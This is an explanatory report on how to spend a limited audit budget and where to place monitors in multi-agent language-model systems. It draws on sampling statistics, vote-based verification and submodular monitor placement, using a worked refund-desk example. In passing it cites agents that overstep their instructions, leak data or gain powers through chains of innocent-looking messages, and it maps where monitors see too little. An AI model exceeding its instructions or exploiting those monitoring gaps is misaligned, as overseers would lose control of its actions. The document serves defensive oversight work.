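# Allocating Audits and Monitors in Multi-Agent AI Systems

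## How multi-agent systems are monitored and what an audit costs

A multi-agent AI system is a set of programs, called agents, that divide a task and send each other messages. Each agent runs a large language model in a loop. The model calls tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the results and chooses the next step. In a common arrangement, one agent, the manager (also called the orchestrator or lead agent), splits the task into parts, assigns them to worker agents and combines their results.

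Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system in commercial use. The lead agent typically starts three to five workers at once, and more than ten for a complex question. Workers report back to the lead and cannot coordinate with each other. At the time, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the words and word fragments that models process and suppliers charge for) as an ordinary chat. Because nobody reads all of this text, operators rely on monitors, which are automatic checks that use fixed rules or a model to score or flag what agents do. They reserve audits, which are closer inspections by a second model or a person, for selected items.

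How to select them is unsettled. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists open questions that include how often to monitor and how to balance automated monitoring against monitoring that people validate.

### Two graphs of one system

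A refund service might have a manager and four workers. The order worker finds the purchase, the policy worker checks the refund rules, the payment worker sends the money and the checking worker confirms that it went out. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar service in its experiments, and one of the ordinary mistakes planted there is that the agent selects the wrong one of two orders. The same mistake could happen here when a customer who bought a kettle and a coat wants to return the coat. The order worker sends the manager the record for the kettle, the manager copies the order number into an instruction, the payment worker refunds the kettle, and the checking worker finds a refund for the kettle and reports success.

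The communication graph of this desk shows which agents can message each other. It has five nodes, one for each agent, and eight directed edges, one in each direction between the manager and each of the four workers. An engineer can draw it before the desk takes its first customer. The error with the order number doesn't change the graph, because the wrong number travelled only along permitted channels.

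The execution graph describes a single run. Its nodes are the things the run produced, such as messages, database records and payment confirmations, and an edge leads from each node to whatever later used it. In the kettle run, one path goes from the order worker's reply through the manager's instruction to the refund. The error reached the payment worker along this path, even though the communication graph has no edge between the order worker and the payment worker.

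The communication graph has many cycles because the manager and workers write back and forth. In an execution graph, though, an output can depend only on earlier outputs, so *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a graph without cycles. If the manager sends the order worker back for another look, the new request and reply become new nodes. Papers differ in what they use as nodes. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps agents and tools as the nodes even when it draws a single run, and compares the routes the run took with a static graph of the routes the design allows.

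An execution graph can only be as accurate as the trace it is built from, which is the ordered record of everything the agents did in one run. Recording software usually stores a trace as spans, each covering one timed step. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in one representative case. The record may also be spread across several logs. In the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, every agent writes its own log, so following a request from agent to agent requires joining the logs first.

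### What an auditor can pick out

The smallest useful item to inspect is an action, in this example the payment worker's call to the payment system. An auditor who inspects it learns the exact amount, recipient and order number, but not whether anyone wanted the payment. The call was well formed and the payment system accepted it. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a medical scheduling agent must keep a patient's old appointment until the clinic confirms a new one. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every call returns a success code, and the only fault is the order of the calls.

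A message is quick to read because it states a claim or an instruction in plain language, but it carries no proof of where its content came from. "Refund the kettle" looks like a valid instruction whatever its source. Anthropic's engineers encountered this problem with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the manager's instruction replaces the user's request inside a worker, so anything the manager delegates looks fully authorised there.

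Auditors can also review everything one agent did, in one run or across many. This can reveal when an agent departs from its role, such as a summarising agent that starts using tools outside its permissions. It works less well when no single agent is at fault. He et al. describe sequences in which each message looks valid but the messages together give an agent powers it should not have.

In such cases, the natural item to check is a group of connected steps. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) lists rules that apply only to a whole path. One forbids any path on which agents read protected material and then publish it, and another caps the total privilege that a path accumulates. A path can break such a rule even if every step passes its own check. The route alone may not be enough to identify an attack, though. In an email assistant that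 He and colleagues examined, one attack took the same route as a legitimate automatic reply, so the detector also had to check the steps' content. Someone also has to decide where the group begins, because the kettle run looks fine if the auditor starts from the manager's instruction to the payment worker.

The remaining option is to audit the whole trace, which contains both a failure and its cause if the logs are complete. The two can be many steps apart. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an out-of-date memory record at step 3 that causes a failure seen at step 18. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that a model auditing a complete run at the end may miss the source of a failure among the surrounding material. A full trace also doesn't help an auditor who checks only that each step finished. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe an expenses agent that files a sightseeing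 tour as a conference activity and pays for it, while every span in the trace is marked as successful.

*Towards an Agent Operating System* calls the unit of observation for agents "undefined" because a single model call is too fine-grained and a full run is too expensive. That description seems accurate today.

### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor's position fixes what it receives and whether it can still prevent anything.

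| Position | What the monitor receives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On one agent | That agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls | What other agents do with its output |
| On a channel | Every message between two agents | Tool calls and all other channels |
| At the manager | All instructions and replies, if all traffic passes through the manager | The workers' own steps in between |
| Before a tool call | The exact action, not yet carried out | Its consequences, and harm that needs no tool |
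| On the final output | What the customer will receive | Side effects along the way |
| Over the stored trace | The whole recorded run | Anything the logs left out, and the chance to step in |

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents offers checks on inputs, outputs and tools, but OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that they do not run everywhere. An input check covers only the first agent in the chain, and an output check covers only the agent that produces the final answer. At the refund desk, they would cover the customer's request and the closing reply but miss the whole exchange about the kettle in between. The guide recommends putting a check next to the tool that has the side effect, in this case the payment system.

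Claude Code monitors agents at several points. According to Anthropic, a model checks shell commands and other risky tool calls before they run. It also checks tasks as the manager delegates them, when it can still recognise a task as the manager's own idea and not the user's. When the worker finishes, the model reviews the worker's full action history. It can refuse a delegation, but after this final review the most it does is attach a warning to the results.

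### Stopping an action or finding it later

A blocking check holds an action until there is a verdict. In OpenAI's toolkit, a person can give that verdict. The run pauses, the application stores the run's state, and work resumes once someone approves or rejects the action. Passing an item from an automatic check to a person is called escalation. Claude Code escalates to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI also lets developers run an input check in parallel with the agent, which saves time, but the agent may already have done some work before the check finds a problem.

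Checks made after the run don't keep the customer waiting, and they give the auditor the full record, but they cannot undo unsafe operations that the agent has already carried out. Wang, Pei and colleagues measured this on 32 small tasks, including order processing and configuration changes. They ran each task three times, and 72 of the 96 runs contained a planted fault, an error that experimenters insert so that they know the right answer. Without intervention, the agent reached the correct final state in 25% of runs and avoided unsafe operations in 50%. Repair after the run raised correct final states to 99% but left safety at 50%, because fixing an order's status does not erase an earlier change to somebody else's order. When a monitor interrupted runs as soon as it detected a fault with high confidence, safety rose to 87.5%.

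The monitor in that experiment found all 72 faulty runs and disturbed none of the 24 clean ones. Nobody should expect that accuracy on live traffic, but the finding about timing does not depend on it, because even a perfect detector cannot stop a morning payment if it reads the trace in the evening. In the runs that stayed unsafe, the damage was done before the monitor's next checkpoint.

### What the budget counts

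The audit budget limits how much can be inspected, and researchers measure it in different units. The simplest is auditor calls, the number of times a second model inspects something. Wang, Lin and colleagues fix the number of calls allowed in each round and measure tokens separately. This is sensible because two calls can differ enormously in the tokens they use. An auditor model uses far fewer tokens to read one message than to read forty with the task description attached. Claude Code's check has two stages. A quick filter produces a single yes-or-no token, and only what it flags goes on to a stage that reasons at length. A budget measured in calls would count each stage as one call.

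In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) had a model audit every action in a set of simulated office tasks. The model averaged 8.15 calls and 47,800 tokens per run, or nearly 5,900 tokens per call. Auditing a thousand such runs a day would use about 48 million tokens, even though each run has only about eight actions.

Blocking checks also delay every action they hold. Zhang and colleagues note that one agent with several tools can generate dozens of records within seconds, while hundreds of harmless agents may be running alongside it. Anthropic reduces the delay by exempting whole classes of action from the model check, including file reads and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later through version control.

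The tightest limit on monitoring is usually the time people have to read. Vorwerck (2026) notes in *Running auto mode in production* that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. People also get worse at reviewing commands with repetition. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, compared with 89% for Anthropic's automatic check.

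### A refund desk with 1,000 runs a day

Suppose the refund desk handles 1,000 runs a day with 40 messages in each, or 40,000 messages in total. Ten of the runs are harmful. For example, they send money to the wrong person or leak a customer's address. The reviewers can read 400 messages a day, which is 1% of the total and equal to the full traces of ten runs.

Any monitor that helps them has two rates that matter:

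- detection rate = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items
- false-alarm rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

Statisticians call these the true-positive and false-positive rates. Neither accounts for prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. At the refund desk, prevalence is 1% of runs.

The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful runs are. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a normal day, with ten harmful runs and 990 harmless ones, it flags eight of the harmful runs and about 50 of the harmless ones. Only about one flag in seven is correct, and reviewers who can read ten runs receive 58. Harmful runs are rarely this scarce in test sets. In the test set Zhang and colleagues used, 81 of 149 runs were unsafe, and the same hypothetical monitor would be right in 95% of its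 flags. They acknowledge that their test set is fairly balanced, whereas harmless runs dominate in many real deployments.

The rates also depend on the item being counted. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's full check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of the 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, a less precise figure because the sample was so small. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is per action, so if false alarms were independent, about 15% of harmless runs with 40 checked actions would contain at least one.

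Prevalence also changes when messages are counted instead of runs. If each harmful run at the refund desk contains exactly one harmful message, 10 of 40,000 messages are harmful, or 0.025%. If the harm comes from how several innocent-looking messages combine, there may be no individually harmful message to count.

In the same amount of time, the reviewers could read one message from each of 400 runs, four messages from each of 100 runs, or ten runs from end to end. They could pick what to read at random or let a monitor pick. A reviewer who sees only the message "refund the kettle" has no particular reason to stop at it, but reading that run from the customer's request onwards takes up a tenth of the day's reading for a single refund.

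## Sampling and voting models of a fixed number of checks

The simplest way to choose the 400 messages that the refund desk's reviewers can read is at random. We also assume that the reviewers recognise harm whenever they have read the messages that reveal it. No real reviewer is this reliable, but the assumption lets us study the choice of messages separately from the reviewers' skill.

### What random reading finds

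If 1% of runs are harmful, reading ten complete runs a day finds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 harmful runs on average, or one every ten days. If each harmful run contains exactly one message that reveals the harm, reading 400 random messages a day finds the same number on average, because ten of the 40,000 messages are revealing and 400 × 10/40,000 = 0.1.

The results differ when a reviewer needs to see two particular messages together. In the kettle run, these are the customer's request to return the coat and the manager's instruction to refund the kettle. A random draw of 400 messages has a 1% chance of including any given message and about a 0.01 × 0.01 chance, or one in 10,000, of including both. With ten such runs a day, reviewers find about 0.001 a day, or one in nearly three years. Reviewing complete runs still finds 0.1 a day, because anyone who opens the run sees both messages.

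Harm can also repeat within a run. If an agent leaks a customer's address in every second message, reading one message is often enough to expose the run, and reading the other 39 adds little. The table gives the average number of harmful runs found per day under each pattern, with 400 messages read in every case.

| What the reviewers read | One revealing message per harmful run | Two messages needed together | Half of the messages revealing |
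|---|---|---|---|
| 400 messages at random | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.8 |
| One message from each of 400 runs | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Four messages from each of 100 runs | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.95 |
| Ten complete runs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reading complete runs finds 0.1 harmful runs a day in every column. It is the safe choice for an operator who doesn't know what form harm will take, but it wastes effort if harm repeats. The yield of the compromise in the third row depends on which four messages reviewers read. If the two decisive messages are adjacent, reading four consecutive messages from each of 100 runs finds about 0.08 harmful runs a day, nearly as many as reading complete runs. It finds none if the decisive messages are four or more places apart.

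### Days without a find

If each check has the same probability p of finding harm, and the checks are independent, then n checks find at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

For ten runs at 1% prevalence, the chance of at least one find is 9.6%, so the reviewers find nothing on about nine days out of ten. To have a 95% chance of at least one find, they need to read 299 runs, which takes a month. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure of 299 for test prompts in AI safety evaluations, and just under 3,000 if the harm rate is one in a thousand. Reading that many runs at the refund desk would take about 300 days.

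The same formula gives an upper bound on prevalence when the reviewers have found nothing. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If all 300 runs reviewed in a month are clean, the desk can say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of its runs are harmful, or ten harmful runs a day, which is the number the example assumes. After one day the bound is about 26%, though the rule of three, which is meant for samples above 30, gives 30%.

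*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) shows how little a short clean record proves. Its robot-control skills had to complete 100 test episodes without a safety abort, but a skill that aborts 1% of the time passes that test 37% of the time. The experimenters later tried four borderline skills on 300 new layouts. Two of these had each aborted once in the original test, but on the new layouts one hardly ever aborted and the other aborted in about one episode in a hundred. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the rule of three in planning and concludes that claiming a damage rate below 1% requires a few hundred runs in each test condition.

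The bound covers only harm that the reviewers would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, therefore considers how thorough the search was before applying the rule. If the reviewers recognise half of the harmful runs they read, finding no harm in 300 runs bounds the rate of harm they would recognise at 1%, and so the true rate at 2%.

Finding no harm in the runs checked is still evidence about the harm rate, and Kaur calculates how strong it is. If the desk's owner is unsure whether 1% or 0.5% of runs are harmful, 138 clean runs halve the odds that the rate is 1%, and 458 cut them to a tenth of their starting value. One day's ten clean runs lower them by about 5%.

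### Why 400 messages may count as 20

The formula for n checks breaks down if the checks are not independent. Messages from one run share a customer, a task and often the same mistake, so each further message brings less news than a message from a different run would. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

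design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of messages read per run and ρ is the correlation between messages of the same run. ρ is zero if one harmful message in a run doesn't make the next more likely to be harmful, and one if all messages in a run are alike. Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent messages that would be equally informative.

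With 40 messages per run and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5. The 400 messages in ten complete runs therefore carry as much information as about 20 independent messages. Treating them as 400 independent observations makes the margin of error too narrow by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20.5.

Whether a correlation of 0.5 is realistic depends on the type of harm. Because harmful runs are rare at the refund desk, the correlation roughly equals the share of a harmful run's messages that are harmful. A correlation of 0.5 therefore corresponds to the last column of the table, where reading complete runs finds 0.1 harmful runs and reading scattered messages finds about twenty times as many. If each harmful run has only one harmful message, the correlation is nearly zero and the 400 messages count as 400 independent ones.

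*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of language models that check agents' actions before execution, finds correlations between 0 and 0.60 among harmless retail cases from the same task. The 31 cases still carried as much information as at least 21 independent ones, because they were spread across 17 tasks. In a trace of 40 messages, a correlation of 0.60 would give a design effect of 24.4.

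The same limit applies to repeated audits. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. More repetitions barely help, because the effective number of ratings cannot exceed 1/ρ. An operator with ten auditor calls would usually learn more about the desk by auditing ten different runs once each than by having the same model audit one run ten times.

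Any safety figure should therefore name the unit it counts. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published numbers. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who follows a suspicious order number through one run has checked one run, however many messages that took.

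### Finding harm and estimating how much there is

Reviewers who want to stop harm should read the runs where they expect to find it. The refund desk's hypothetical monitor flags 58 runs a day, eight of them harmful, so ten flagged runs contain about 1.4 harmful ones on average, compared with 0.1 among ten random runs. But the share of flagged runs that are harmful, about 14%, is a very poor estimate of the desk's overall harm rate, which is 1%.

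*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows this bias in a small example. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true average is 0.5. The auditor checks every case with a predicted outcome above 0.5 and only a tiny share of the rest. Even if the predictions are perfect, the average among audited cases is about 0.75, and more audits under the same policy won't move it towards 0.5.

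The standard remedy is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It weights each audited case by the inverse of its probability of selection:

estimated harmful runs = sum of 1/π over the harmful runs that reviewers found

where π is the probability that a particular run would be selected for reading. A run with a 10% chance of selection stands for ten runs, and one with a 1% chance stands for a hundred. On average, the weights restore exactly what selection distorted. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) gives the conditions: every probability must be above zero, and the design of the audit must fix it in advance. Analysts who reconstruct the probabilities from data afterwards generally lose the guarantee. If reviewers read only flagged runs, the unflagged ones have probability zero, and no weighting can recover the harm among them.

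Suppose the reviewers read eight of the 58 flagged runs and two of the 942 unflagged ones, picking at random within each group. A harmful run found among the flagged counts as 58/8, or about seven. One found among the unflagged counts as 942/2 = 471. The estimate is correct on average but varies widely from day to day. The monitor misses two harmful runs a day, and the reviewers will find one of these only about once every 235 days. Until then their estimate averages eight a day instead of ten, and on the day they find one it jumps by 471. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which uses the same weights to correct errors in the training of language models, gives the same warning about small audit probabilities.

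Even so, the mixed plan finds about 1.1 harmful runs a day, eleven times as many as purely random reading. Under either plan, a single day's estimate has a standard deviation of about 31 runs around the true value of ten. Splitting the reading into five runs picked by the monitor and five picked at random lowers the finds to 0.7 a day and the standard deviation to about 21. A modest random share thus reduces the number of finds, but only the random reads allow the estimate to account for harmful runs the monitor misses.

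It also protects against a monitor, or a history of past errors, that has gone out of date. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tested this on pools of 4,000 artificial records. In one deliberately severe scenario, the true quantity changed while everything visible to the auditor stayed the same. With about 100 audits, sampling guided by past errors had a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. Intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so 88.9% of the time under guided sampling and 93.9% under uniform sampling. Both methods used the correct weights, which remove bias but can't make up for auditing the wrong records. The scenario was built to produce this result, so it shows that guided sampling can fail, but not how often it does.

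When the history is reliable, targeting checks can also improve the estimate. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that learns, as labeling proceeds, which tasks benefit most from another human label. It matched the estimation error of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another. These reductions are useful, but far smaller than the gains targeting can bring in the number of problems found.

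The US Internal Revenue Service needs its audits to recover money and to provide an accurate estimate of non-compliance. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) used the agency's audit data to test whether one selection method could do both. The method produced comparable revenue and unbiased estimates, but the estimates had higher variance.

### Nine votes and a limited number of checks

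In the sampling models, a check detects harm without changing the outcome. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, models checks that do change the outcome, and asks which cases to check when the only evidence is how a group of agents voted.

In Krishnamaneni's model, nine workers answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a refund is due. The majority's answer stands unless a verifier checks the case and replaces it with its own. In 90% of cases conditions are ordinary, and each worker errs independently with probability 20%. In the other 10% there is a shared failure. For instance, all nine may have received the order worker's record for the kettle when the customer was returning the coat. Each worker then errs with probability 80% in one version of the model and 90% in another. The verifier errs 2% of the time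 under either condition. Someone who sees only the votes cannot tell which condition applies.

The value of a check is the majority's error rate at a given vote split minus the verifier's error rate at that split. Krishnamaneni calls this the expected error reduction and proves that, with a fixed number of equally expensive checks, the best rule based on vote splits starts where the reduction is largest and works downwards. The proof is short: moving a check from a split with a lower gain to one with a higher gain always reduces the total error. What remains is to find out which splits those are. The model's equations give these values:

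| Vote | Share of cases (80% version) | Majority wrong (80% version) | Share of cases (90% version) | Majority wrong (90% version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 13.4% | 10.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| 8–1 | 30.2% | 10.0% | 31.1% | 12.5% |
| 7–2 | 30.2% | 10.1% | 28.9% | 6.0% |
| 6–3 | 17.9% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| 5–4 | 8.3% | 26.0% | 7.5% | 20.8% |

In the 80% version, checking close votes reduces error more than checking at random. The 5–4 and 6–3 votes make up 26.15% of cases, and checking all of them lowers the overall error from 11.57% to 7.93%. The same number of random checks lowers it only to 9.06%. Ranking cases by expected error reduction selects the same close votes, so it gives the same result.

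In the 90% version, checking close votes reduces the error less than checking at random. Checking close votes covers 24.06% of cases and lowers the error from 11.75% to 9.98%, whereas random checks lower it to 9.41%. Ranked checks lower it to 6.73%. They start with the unanimous votes, move on to the 5–4 votes, and use the few remaining checks on 8–1 votes.

The reversal comes from how often a shared failure produces unanimity. If each of nine workers is wrong with probability 80% during a shared failure, all nine err together in 0.8^9, or 13%, of shared failures. Under ordinary conditions, each worker is right with probability 80%, so all nine agree on the correct answer equally often. A unanimous vote is therefore no evidence of which condition applies, and the chance that it is wrong stays at 10%, the frequency of shared failures. If each worker is instead wrong with probability 90% during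 a shared failure, all nine err together in 39% of shared failures. Unanimity is then evidence of a shared failure, and nearly a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

The table also shows that 5–4 votes are worth checking in both versions, but in the 90% version the rule for close votes uses more than two-thirds of its checks on 6–3 votes. The majority is wrong in only 4.2% of those votes, so a verifier with a 2% error rate can correct little. With a budget just large enough to check the 5–4 votes, an operator would still do better than by checking at random, with an overall error of 10.3% rather than 11.0%. The ranking of the rules therefore depends on the size of the budget as well as the severity of the failure.

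Checking with a bad verifier can raise the error rate. If the verifier reads the same false record as the workers, and so always errs in a shared failure, checking every case in the 80% version raises the error from 11.57% to 11.80%. Checking only the 5–4 votes gave the lowest error of the cutoffs Krishnamaneni tried, 10.39%, so an operator should stop there even with money left over. At the refund desk, the checking worker must look up the customer's request, because comparing the refund with the manager's instruction would repeat the error.

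Whoever allocates the checks also needs to know how the votes split. Krishnamaneni considers a hierarchy in which three team leads each collect three votes and report to a manager. If the leads forward only their team's majority, the final verdict differs from the majority of all nine votes in 54 of the 512 possible voting patterns, and the manager can't see the margin. If they forward the number of yes votes instead, the manager can work out both the overall majority and the margin, and still receives three messages instead of nine.

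### How far the voting model carries

Krishnamaneni's numbers are exact calculations over all 512 patterns, with no language model involved. The calculations assume equally skilled workers, yes-or-no votes, checks that take equal resources, and workers who err independently once the condition is fixed. They also assume that the operator knows all the error rates. This last assumption matters most in practice, because the ranking reverses between failure error rates of 80% and 90%, and few operators could know which rate applies to their system.

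Real models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, the design effect formula, with judges in place of messages, makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower average of 0.21 among ten judges, but a stronger dependence among the most accurate models.

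Kohli's results also indicate which version of the voting model is closer to the truth, at least for that task. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. When they disagreed, the majority was wrong on 37% of items, so a verifier with few checks should still start with the split votes. In Krishnamaneni's 90% version, the verifier should start with the unanimous votes, because 24% of those verdicts would be wrong, compared with about 9% of the others. But Kohli's judges all read the correct sentences, and their shared errors came from the models. Workers who have inherited a false record have a further reason to be wrong together, so the result may not carry over to a desk like the one in the example.

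To measure how often votes are wrong, Krishnamaneni recommends checking a sample of cases at every vote split against trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted set to identify shared mistakes. Both methods need cases that were not selected for looking suspicious, which the random share of the budget can also supply. An operator who never checks unanimous votes will not learn when those votes are wrong.

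Signals other than the vote count can also distinguish among unanimous votes. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares the reasons a model gives for eight identical answers to a medical question. The idea is that the reasons should agree when the answers are based on knowledge and diverge when they are based on a common misconception. A second test retrieves evidence against the agreed answer and checks whether the agreement holds. If such signals work, an operator could rank cases within the 9–0 group.

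### Spending effort where it improves most

Krishnamaneni's ranking is an instance of the old economic rule that the next unit of effort should go where it brings the largest improvement, or the largest improvement per unit of cost when costs differ. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) applies the same idea to a chain of agents, to decide which stage to review instead of which vote to check. Review should go to the stage where it most improves the final result, which may not be the stage with the most errors.

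The difference comes from how errors spread downstream. In Azevedo's main example, a generator writes code, a reviewer corrects it, three parallel checks test the result, and a final gate decides whether to release it. An error that gets past the reviewer reaches all three checks, so correcting it at the reviewer stage protects three branches. Azevedo therefore advises improving the reviewer stage, or simplifying the routing after it, before spending more effort at the gate. Similarly, when two branches draw on one source, the source deserves priority over the point where they meet. In the simulation, quality at that point fell by 29% when the shared source failed, although the average over all cases looked almost normal.

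Azevedo also shows how a review budget can distort the evidence used to set it. In the reconstructed workflow, 62% of the reviewer stage's results were right before correction and 90% after. Someone who sees only the corrected figure will conclude that the stage needs little attention and may withdraw the checks that raised it to 90%. Operators should record both figures.

These recommendations have weaker support than the arithmetic of sampling. Azevedo's simulations use the same assumptions as the theory, do not compare the method with strong alternatives, and treat agents as independent once their inputs are fixed. Krishnamaneni's model, which gives the same rule, suggests that this kind of independence is risky to assume, although it still assumes a version of it within each condition.

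The rule also cannot make up for a budget that is too small. In Azevedo's example, an agent is right 55% of the time, and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the output they review. They would have to review at least 85% of the agent's output for 80% of the final results to be correct.

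## Models of monitor placement and random inspection

A monitor on an agent or a channel usually stays in place from one run to the next. An operator with only a few monitors therefore has to choose where to put them before knowing which run will go wrong. Engineers who place sensors in water pipes face the same problem, and much of the theory comes from their work.

### Choosing positions by coverage

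The usual approach starts from a list of incidents, real or simulated, and a record of where each one was visible. In lecture slides, Leskovec (2017) states the problem for outbreaks that spread through a network. For each outbreak i, the record gives the time at which it reaches each node. The task is to choose the set of nodes S that maximises

f(S) = Σ P(i) × fᵢ(S)

where P(i) is the probability of outbreak i and fᵢ(S) is the reward for detecting it with monitors at S. The cost of S must stay within a budget, and if all monitors cost the same, this means choosing at most b nodes. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if any monitor in S sees the outbreak and 0 otherwise. f(S) is then the coverage, the share of outbreaks that the monitors detect. Other versions give a higher reward for earlier detection.

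For AI agents, the outbreaks are harmful runs, and the execution graph of each run shows which agents and channels the harm passed through. Trying every set of monitor positions soon becomes impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 positions out of 100. The greedy algorithm instead adds one monitor at a time, each time choosing the position that increases coverage most.

Suppose the refund desk has records of 12 past incidents and can afford two monitors.

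| Position | Incidents a monitor there would have caught |
|---|---|
| At the manager | 3 to 9 |
| On the order worker | 1 to 6 |
| Before the payment call | 7 to 12 |

The greedy algorithm starts with the manager, which covers seven incidents. The order worker would add only incidents 1 and 2, and the payment call would add 10, 11 and 12, so the algorithm picks the payment call and covers ten incidents in total. The best pair is the order worker and the payment call, which cover all twelve.

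Coverage has diminishing returns: a monitor adds less when others already watch some of the same incidents. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. For any set A contained in a larger set B, and any node s outside B,

f(A ∪ {s}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {s}) − f(B)

In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value if f is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when a monitor is added. At each step, adding all b nodes of the best set would close the gap in value between the greedy set and the best set. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of these nodes separately sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one node closes 1/b of it or more. The greedy algorithm picks a node that is at least as good. After b steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/b)^b of the best value, and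 this fraction is always below 1/e. For two monitors, the guarantee is 75%, compared with the 83% achieved in the refund desk example.

Leskovec, Krause and colleagues (2007), in *Cost-effective outbreak detection in networks*, applied this to detecting contaminants in a water network and to choosing which blogs to read to catch stories early. They also used submodularity to save computing time. The gain from adding a node cannot increase as the set grows, so an old estimate is an upper limit, and the algorithm can skip any node whose old estimate is below another node's current gain.

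When monitors differ in cost, picking the one with the most benefit per unit of cost can fail, as the course notes *outbreak detection* show. Suppose the budget is 100, one monitor costs 1 and catches two incidents, and another costs 100 and catches 100. The first has the better ratio, but buying it leaves too little for the second. The CELF algorithm of Leskovec and colleagues therefore runs the greedy choice twice, once by benefit per cost and once by benefit alone, and keeps the better result. This guarantees about 32% of the best possible value. BRA-Audit also uses a greedy scheduler, to decide what to audit during a run.

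### Monitors that need each other

The 63% guarantee no longer holds when two monitors together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. The kettle run is an example, because only comparing the customer's request with the manager's instruction reveals the error.

Suppose ten incidents are of this kind, and two other positions would each catch one further incident. With a budget of two monitors, the greedy algorithm picks those two positions, because neither position in the useful pair catches anything alone. It therefore catches two incidents instead of ten. The operator can fix this by letting the algorithm choose the pair as a single option that counts as two monitors, but only if someone knows which pairs matter. With 100 positions, there are 4,950 possible pairs.

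False alarms can also break the guarantee, because they can make an extra monitor counterproductive. If the new monitor catches one more harmful run but also sends reviewers 50 harmless ones, the reviewers may find fewer harmful runs than before. Operators who want to use the greedy algorithm should therefore measure coverage by the harmful runs reviewers find among those flagged, and check that adding a monitor doesn't lower it.

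### Central agents

Without a list of incidents, an operator can use the communication graph alone to find the best-connected agents and monitor those. Degree centrality ranks nodes by their number of edges. Katz centrality adds up all the routes from one node to another, with less weight on longer routes. At the refund desk, the manager ranks first on both measures because all eight edges begin or end there. The manager is also the best single position in the example with 12 incidents, but it isn't part of the best pair.

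*Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira, 2026) studies control systems, such as water and transport networks, in which an attacker adds false data to the messages that some nodes send to their neighbours. Each monitor has a list of numbers, one per attacked node, measuring how strongly false data from that node shows up at the monitor. The numbers come from a version of Katz centrality adjusted for the monitors' alarm thresholds. When the attack can be arbitrarily strong, the paper's bound on the damage is finite only if the monitors have as many linearly independent lists as there are attacked nodes, however central the monitors are.

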